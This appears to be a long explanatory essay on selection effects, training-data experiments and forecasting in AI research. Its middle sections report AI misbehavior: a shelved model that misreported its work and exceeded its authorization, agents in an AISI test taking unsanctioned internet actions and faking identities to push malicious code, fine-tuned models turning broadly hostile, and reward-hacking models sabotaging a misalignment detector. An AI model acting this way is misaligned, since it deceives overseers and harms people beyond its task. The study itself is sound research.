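Test designers can create a jump in scores by how they choose questions. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, and its creators chose questions that were difficult for GPT-3, so similar models were bound to do badly. If a different model family does better, part of the improvement may be because the questions were selected to match GPT-3's mistakes.

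### Models that reach the public

Surveys of how well AI systems behave have similar problems. Developers test their models before release and hold back some that do badly. Even if a survey of every well-known chatbot found that nearly all of them usually follow instructions and decline dangerous requests, it would not by itself show that training reliably produces such behavior.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the task it was authorized to do. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization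 and on telling users about its work. But it was less inclined than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

A survey of released models would leave this one out, and such omissions can skew the results. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of finished models stay within their instructions, and that 95% of these and 20% of the rest pass the developer's tests. Of every 100 models, 38 well-behaved ones and 12 others would be released. Such a survey would then find that 76% behave well, compared with 40% of all finished models. One shelved model isn't enough to estimate the real percentages, but it does show that OpenAI's tests can stop a release.

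Developers also retrain models that fail. OpenAI plans to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model and give it further reinforcement learning for later releases, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If the next version passes, a list of released models will include only the success. If a developer always retrains until a model passes its tests, every model it releases will have passed, whether it usually needs one attempt or ten.

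Released models are the right population to survey for a customer who wants to know whether a released model is likely to behave well, but not for anyone asking how often training yields good behavior or how a company's unreleased models behave inside its own systems. Released models are also almost certain to do well on their developer's own tests, but that testing filters out only the faults it detects.

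### Incidents that make the news

Reports of AI misbehavior have the opposite bias. People don't publish reports of agents that just do their tasks, so a collection of published incidents contains only failures. These incidents can refute the claim that something never happens, but estimating how often it happens also requires the number of uneventful runs. The number of reports may also rise merely because more people are using AI agents or looking for misbehavior.

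In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Incident Report*, which did include the uneventful runs. AISI had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs altogether. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI staff reviewed all the runs and found that in ten of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

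Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gave the number of runs in the text of its article, though a reader of the headline would not learn that 112 of the 122 runs contained no such action. Overall, 8% of runs did, but this average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
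| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8% therefore depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model. If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the share would probably have been closer to a fifth.

The number of actions is an even poorer guide to frequency, because most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent also left accounts and files online with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. So the ten runs were not independent, and the usual formulas for the margin of error don't apply.

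The test conditions limit how far the rate can be generalized. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or not to use the internet beyond downloading tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended task, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and can't say how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

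Stating the number of runs doesn't remove every selection effect either. People outside AISI know about this evaluation because something alarming happened in it. If AISI had carried out nine other evaluations of the same size without any incident, the rate across all ten would be 0.8%. But earlier incidents may have gone unnoticed, and AISI is now checking its past evaluations for them.

All 43 runs of Mythos 5 used a model that Anthropic had already trained, so they indicate how often that model misbehaves in this test, but not how often Anthropic's training procedure would produce a model with the same tendency. As evidence about training, AISI's survey has at most seven cases, one for each model, and several of those models may come from the same developer using similar methods.

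### What a survey has to report

A base rate needs a defined population, including the unit being counted. "Ten in 122" is a rate per run, and the rate per trained model or per product could be very different. The report should also explain how cases were selected. If they were included because a developer tested for them or a journalist took an interest, adding more cases selected the same way won't correct the bias.

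Researchers should fix the criterion before they look at the results. In a search for jumps, for example, they could require every model below a stated size to score within two points of guessing and the largest to score at least ten points above guessing, on a metric chosen in advance. Some tasks that seem to show jumps would miss the cutoff, and readers could estimate how many would pass by chance. Researchers should also fix a criterion for misbehavior in advance. Testers can apply "outside the intended scope" more consistently if they wrote down the scope before the agents started.

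Finally, the report has to include the cases that lack the property and those the researchers dropped. For benchmark tasks, these are the curves that are smooth, flat or too noisy to classify. For alignment, a useful survey would count every model that a developer finished training in a given period, including any it shelved or retrained. GPT-6.1 Astra would then count as a failure, and a successor built on the same base as another attempt.

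## Experiments that change the training data to test an explanation

A survey can show how common a property is, but to find its cause, researchers change one part of the training and check whether the property becomes more or less common. An explanation of an apparently improbable outcome is worth having if developers can use it to predict which changes to the training data would make the outcome more or less likely.

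Suppose a model starts insulting people after its developers train it on faulty code. One possible explanation is that any faulty code has this effect. Another is that the model has learned to act like someone who slips faults into the work of people who trust him. The insults are likely under both explanations, so they favor neither. The developers then train another copy on equally faulty code, but this time the requests for the code come from a teacher who needs bad examples for a class. This copy insults nobody. If that result had a 10% chance under the first explanation and a 90% chance under the second, it favors the second by 9 to 1.

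### The coin at the end of the level

An early experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained programs on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the programs generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skillfully as before. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what training rewarded.

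The score alone can make this look like partial success. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the program collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline program. The trained program was probably just picking up coins that lay in its path, and its small lead may have come from avoiding monsters.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more programs, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. A share of 2%, or about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, was enough to make the programs much more likely to go for the coin in new levels, and larger shares helped further. The same architecture and training method could therefore produce a coin-seeking program. The original programs had failed because no training level rewarded seeking the coin more than going right. (A vast number of odd rules would also have fit the 2,000 altered levels, so the result is awkward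 for a simple counting argument.)

The researchers also tested what the original programs had learned. The coin had always been beside a wall, so "go to the wall" fit the training levels too. The researchers built levels with a wall that the program could walk through, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. However, the part of the program that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so training had produced two different unintended rules in one program.

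How much variety the training needs depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of a level was enough for a program to learn to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that programs trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept relying on its location until it could appear in quite a large region.

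### When a simpler rule wins

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe to describe when a learner will prefer a simple rule to an accurate one. After n training examples, the cost of a solution is roughly

cost = n × L + λ × ln n

where L is the solution's average loss per example and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the lower cost is more probable, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If two rules fit the data equally well, the simpler one has the lower cost however many examples there are. If the simpler rule makes extra errors, their cost grows in proportion to n, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm.

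In an invented case, the simpler rule has an extra loss of 0.01 per example and a λ 10 lower than that of the accurate rule. The simpler rule is favored until about 9,100 examples, where 0.01 × n equals 10 × ln n. If the researchers change the data so that the extra loss doubles to 0.02, the accurate rule becomes favored at about 4,200 examples.

The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, not gradient descent, and CoinRun programs learn from reward rather than from this kind of loss. So it can't explain why 2% was enough, but it does show why a few well-chosen examples can matter more than many that fit both rules.

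### Insecure code and hostile answers

A more surprising case comes from language models. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further, on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure answers. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. It suggested that someone tired of her husband hire a killer. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* puts the rate of misaligned answers at 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

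This is emergent misalignment, the second sense of "emergent" described at the start. Betley's team discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it seemed so unlikely because people describe the training as "producing insecure code" and the result as "being generally evil", and these descriptions have little in common. So the result was improbable given what researchers believed, but that doesn't make it improbable in repeated runs of the same fine-tuning.

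*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two controls that Betley and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause broad misalignment, so neither further training nor code in general was responsible. Fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes didn't cause it either. The second result counts against the idea that training on insecure code is harmful whatever the context, and fits the idea that a model learns something from an assistant who deceives its users.

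The educational framing used as a control limits when the bad behavior appears, but it doesn't always prevent the model from learning it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on educational insecure code were still misaligned when the test prompt included a cue from that training. With the cue, they gave misaligned answers 25.2% of the time when asked what they would do as ruler of the world, and 20.5% of the time when asked about gender roles. Claude had written the training answers for these models. When GPT-4.1 wrote the training answers itself, misalignment was close to zero even with the cue.

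The 20% figure also depends on the test. It is a share of answers to the only eight questions in Betley's original test suite, not a share of training runs or ordinary conversations. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that the rate can shift substantially when a different model grades the same answers or the cutoff changes. They tested eight open models on 13 datasets with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. Models with the same rate on the original questions could behave badly in quite different ways. Control models trained on the same requests with good answers showed close to zero misalignment, so the effect itself doesn't come from the choice of questions.

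### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, and none of the matching sets of good advice did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the effect can't depend on undoing that training.

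Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. They conclude that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and artificially strengthened each one. Ten of these influenced misalignment most, and the strongest of the ten, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it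 suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The researchers chose these features because strengthening them had this effect, so the effect was expected. Cases they hadn't used to rank the features provide better evidence. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though behavioral tests found no misalignment at that level. Making 25% of the answers bad was enough to produce misalignment with health advice, and 75% was enough with code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening single features.

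On this account, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, including villains. Gradient descent strengthens the model's imitation of a villain because this makes all the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable at once, and the model picks up the villain's other habits as well. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates the influential features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is suggestive, but the documents may only resemble what the features represent. A direct test would be to pretrain a model without such stories and see whether fine-tuning on bad advice had less effect.

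The account also implies that a little good data should reverse the change, even if it comes from another field. Wang and colleagues trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. A similarly short round of training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, so the unrelated data had mainly suppressed the spread of the behavior rather than the insecure coding itself.

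### Why the narrow solution loses

A model that learned to write insecure code but behaved well in every other way would also have fit Betley's training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied why fine-tuning doesn't usually produce such a model. They found that the general solution, broad misalignment, is more efficient than the narrow one, meaning that it lowers the loss more for a given size of change to the weights. It is also more stable, meaning that small disturbances to the weights spoil it less. Li and colleagues describe this work as showing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

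The formula for simple and accurate rules may explain why. The narrow solution needs either a general tendency to give bad answers plus a way to recognize when not to, or a separate habit that applies only to code. The fine-tuning data contain no ordinary questions with good answers, so hostility elsewhere doesn't increase the loss. "Give bad answers" therefore resembles "go right" in CoinRun before anyone moved the coin. Turner's team also found that the simplest possible change to a single weight matrix can be enough to cause the effect, which fits the claim about efficiency.

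Once this is known, broad misalignment is no longer a remarkable coincidence. Suppose a forecaster would have given it a 1% chance before 2025, so that seeing it would have meant 6.6 bits of surprise. If she now gives a 90% chance that training on a new set of bad advice will cause it, and it does, her surprise is only 0.15 bits. The experiments justify her change of mind because they covered many datasets, and matching sets of good advice had no such effect.

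She should be less confident about an untested model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports experiments with secure and insecure code on models from four families, with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. Models that were better aligned at the start got worse during training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), though they may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. The paper also cites a 2025 study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

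### Disputes about the explanation

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, which depends on the training data, and that talk of evil personas is misleading. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used each model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to the training data. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

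The correlation is impressive, but it makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which reduces noise, and for each model they reported the layer that gave the best result. The distances also predict only which prompts will be most affected, not whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

They then changed the format of the training data but kept the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a computer function that returns the same advice, and insecure code into a conversation about code. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. Wang and colleagues had also found a weaker effect with code but attributed it to how they had generated the data. This experiment suggests the format itself matters.

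Format also affects whether models share an internal "direction" of misalignment. Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models trained on different bad datasets change in nearly the same direction, usually with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Li and colleagues compared a wider range of datasets:

| Model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
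|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, although removing that model's own direction reduced its misalignment. A developer who used the same correction for every dataset could therefore worsen some models.

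These results refute the idea that all fine-tuning on bad answers activates the same evil character on every prompt. They are compatible with most of what Wang and colleagues found. That team identified several influential features. Different mixtures of them were active after training on different datasets, and insecure code stood out from the rest. Fine-tuning may strengthen a feature more for some prompts than for others. Domingues and colleagues point out that the rival explanations still rest on different models, data and training methods, which makes them hard to test against one another.

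An experiment can also mislead when a change to the data alters more than the researchers intended. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen model that became misaligned after training on risky financial advice. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model and even make it immune to a further round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again, and the apparent fast cure largely disappeared. Wang and colleagues used different data for their quick cure, but the same check is worth running on it.

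### Reward hacking and permission to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic reported misalignment that arose in reinforcement learning without a dataset of bad answers. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how tasks were scored (reward hacking), for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. According to The Decoder's *strict anti hacking prompts make ai models more likely to sabotage*, the model also produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being caught. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming work.

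Anthropic next changed the training instructions to tell the model explicitly that reward hacking was allowed. This technique, called inoculation prompting, reduced the broader misalignment. Strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. Both here and in the comparison between secretly insecure code and insecure code for a class, what the model generalizes seems to depend on whether the behavior breaks a rule.

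*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Misalignment rose at about the time models began to hack, while models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. This comparison alone can't establish the cause, because the researchers didn't choose which runs would learn to hack, and those runs may have differed in other ways. Changing the instructions is a better test, and models that hacked under inoculation prompts ended up about as well aligned as models that had never hacked.

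One explanation is that a model that learns to reward hack becomes misaligned because it regards hacking as wrong and so comes to see itself as a wrongdoer. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this by first training a model on synthetic documents until it held that reward hacking was compatible with good behavior. The model kept this view in debates and under adversarial questioning, and it judged its own hacking more favorably. If the explanation were right, the model should have stayed aligned when it learned to hack, but it still became misaligned. Either the explanation is wrong or the model's stated belief had little influence on what it learned.

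Another explanation, which doesn't involve beliefs, is that gradient descent has less to change in the weights if the instructions already make a model hack, so less carries over to situations without those instructions. If so, instructions that elicit more hacking should give more protection. Anthropic found this relationship in a separate study of inoculation prompting, but it was noisy, and longer training sometimes weakened the protection. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) applied the technique to Betley's insecure-code data. A suitable instruction during training suppressed the broad misalignment by default, though other prompts could still bring it out.

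Reward hacking doesn't always have such wide effects. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, its misalignment score on their main test was 0%, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was more active in this model too.

### Demonstrations and base rates

Researchers built most of these models to show an effect. Rao and colleagues used financial advice because it had produced the strongest misalignment in earlier work. Turner's team looked for the setup that produced the most misalignment while keeping answers coherent, and reached 40% misaligned answers with 99% coherence in a model with 14 billion weights. Such models are useful for studying causes, but their rate of misalignment is not the rate to expect in models that weren't built to show it.

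More natural data had weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Anthropic's study is closer to how companies train their models, but it too shows only that a particular setup can lead to misalignment, not how often training runs do.

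The published datasets are also a selected group, much like the incidents that reach the news. Researchers have reported emergent misalignment after training on unpopular tastes in art and music and on scatological answers, but they are less likely to publish a result about an unusual dataset that didn't cause it. Even the careful comparison by Domingues and colleagues can't correct for this, because they chose datasets already known to cause the effect and trained each model only once on each.

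To estimate the base rate, researchers would need a random sample of the fine-tuning jobs that developers and their customers run. They would test every model before and after training, with the same questions and grading, and repeat some jobs with new random seeds.

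## Forecasts made before the outcome was known

The forecaster who gave emergent misalignment a 1% chance was imaginary, but since 2021 several groups have asked real people to put probabilities on AI results in advance. Because a forecasting question has to describe the outcome before anybody knows it, nobody can pick out the oddest result afterwards and ask how likely it was. Both hits and misses are therefore informative, as the match between the coin tosses and the stranger's note was.

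Even when a forecast is made in advance, people can disagree about what the question means. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the prediction seemed to have failed, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025), objected that these are different quantities. Someone who is sure that 23 panelists in 100 will choose "rapid progress" may give almost no chance to a majority choosing it. According to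 a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then corrected its wording.

### Calibration and the logarithmic score

A forecaster is calibrated if things she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, things she calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time, and so on. One event can't show whether she is calibrated, and a calibrated forecaster may still know little. If fifty of a hundred questions turn out "yes", someone who gives every question a 50% chance is calibrated. Someone who gives fifty questions a 90% chance and the other fifty a 10% chance is also calibrated if 45 of the first group and 5 of the second turn out "yes", and her forecasts are far more useful.

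The logarithmic score takes both qualities into account. The forecaster's penalty for each question is her surprise at the outcome in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability she gave it. The person who always says 50% gets a penalty of 1 bit per question, and the better-informed one gets 0.47 bits on average. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, her penalty is infinite.

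The score also rewards honesty. If she believes that an event has probability q but states p, her expected penalty is

−q × log₂ p − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. With a true belief of 10%, she expects to pay 0.47 bits if she says 10%, 0.68 if she says 1%, and 1 if she says 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

### Contests and panels since 2021

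In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters competed for prizes on the platform Hypermind. One benchmark was MATH, a set of contest problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Even that 2025 forecast had seemed surprisingly high to Steinhardt. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual result for June 2022 was 50.3%.

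On MMLU the forecasters expected 57.1%, and the best system reached about 68%. The MMLU and MATH results were both far into the tails of their forecasts, partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider forecast might have covered the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

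The record on MATH came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the forecasts would have looked much better, although AI progress would have been practically the same.

Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool that let it run code, and a reader asked whether such results should count. The rules barred calculators, since a program that can test a thousand candidate answers needs much less problem-solving skill.

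The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions and others were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results. The last column converts them into penalties. (QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.)

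| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Penalties in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 3.4 and 2.2 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.8 and 2.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.3 and 1.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.4 and 3.5 |

The superforecasters' penalties add up to 15 bits and the experts' to 9. If the four results were independent, the difference would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But over all 38 questions that had resolved by then, the two groups were about equally accurate.

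The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results show the same tendency. In late 2025, the institute asked the LEAP panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

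That conclusion is probably right, but this test is weak evidence for it. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The question also asked for the highest score by any model, so luck was much more likely to raise the result than lower it.

Other results support the institute's reading. Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist who expected more progress than most, forecast that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for an AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was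 about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one, but mathematicians have not yet validated the result.

Some people have overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that one series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which didn't happen. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. These are isolated public statements, so they can't show how common overestimates were.

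### When many forecasts miss together

Suppose a forecaster lists 40 things that AI systems might do next year and gives each a probability of 10%. If she is calibrated, about four should happen. If the events are independent, the probability that exactly k of them happen is

C(40, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(40 − k)

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from 40. Adding this up for ten or more events gives about 0.5%. Ten successes would then be strong evidence that her probabilities were too low.

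The events aren't independent, though, because one general advance raises scores on many benchmarks at once. A language model that gets better at algebra usually gets better at programming and law exams too. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fast year, in which each event has a 30% chance, and an 80% chance of an ordinary year, in which each has a 5% chance. Every event still has a 10% chance overall, and the forecaster should still expect four on average. But the probability of ten or more rises from 0.5% to about 16%, nearly all of it from fast years.

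If ten events happen, the forecaster can be almost certain that it was a fast year. She may have underestimated how often such years come, or how much happens in them. Correcting that one mistake changes all 40 forecasts, so she doesn't need a separate explanation for each of the ten capabilities. This also makes ten surprises in one year much weaker evidence against her calibration than ten surprises spread over unrelated subjects.

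Language models produced all four AI results from the 2022 tournament, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four, and the figure of 65 to 1 in favor of the experts is too high. The forecasters' mistake seems to have been about AI rather than technology in general, since they were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

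A general advance can't explain all of the forecasting errors, however, because they differed between benchmarks. In Steinhardt's first contest, the odds of a correct answer were seven times what forecasters expected on MATH, but only 1.6 times on MMLU. Progress was slower than expected on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading changes. The MATH result had a separate cause, since Google had trained the record-holding model, Minerva, on a large amount of mathematical text. A capability needs a separate explanation when it improves faster or slower than progress elsewhere would suggest.

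### Detailed scenarios

A scenario makes many forecasts at once. If it contains 20 claims, and each has an 80% chance of coming true given that the earlier ones do, the probability that all of them come true is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Its author should expect at least one claim to be false. The low probability doesn't refute the scenario, because any equally detailed alternative is improbable too.

But the low probability doesn't excuse wrong claims. About 16 of the 20 claims should come true. If the claims are independent, eight or fewer will come true only about once in 10,000 cases, so such a result would count heavily against the author's judgment.

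The best-known example is "AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming at a leading company during 2027, then speed up AI research until they become superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its authors, called themselves "highly uncertain" and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that vague statements are more likely to be true, but working through specific events is valuable even when they are unlikely. He says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

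The critic Gary Marcus dismissed the story as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. More usefully, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) made contrary predictions, including that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027, although people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

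AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first part of the story with events. The authors found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of their qualitative predictions were on track. Here are some of the measurements:

| Measure | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
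| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Other people also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* predicted a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81%.

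The 65% figure is an average by category. The authors chose this method because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have dominated. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The pace also depends on which prediction is used. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a given success rate. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the authors' 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace of a line they had originally published by mistake.

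The authors also gave their forecast of how much AI speeds up software research a very low grade. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the grade mostly reflected a lower estimate of the speedup in early 2025, rather than slower progress since then. The authors admit that some of their successful qualitative predictions were easy because they described things that were already true at publication.

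The grading is good evidence about the pace of AI in 2025 but much weaker evidence about the takeoff predicted for 2027, because someone who expected steady progress with no takeoff could have made most of the same predictions for 2025. The forecasters used the grade to lengthen their timetable. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

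Later evidence moved the estimate the other way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90% in August. By November METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to imply a 1.7 times speedup from AI, which is five months ahead of "AI 2027" on that measure.

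Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance. If METR's figure is taken at face value, that is more than 4.6 bits of surprise. But the figure is an estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If the true rate were near the bottom of this range, the outcome would be much less surprising under the model.

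An author's record with earlier scenarios is also evidence. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", was accurate enough that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* jokes that he "got it all right" before listing exceptions. For example, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as he had predicted, and the US limited chip exports well over a year earlier than he had predicted. The record is impressive, but it is famous partly because of a selection effect, since few people reread the 2021 scenarios that went wrong.

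### Choosing a base rate for something new

A capability that no system has yet had gives forecasters no past successes to count. An old rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace still produces a number. Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance every year, and that every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. After n years without the event, the probability that it happens within the next m years is

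m / (n + m + 1)

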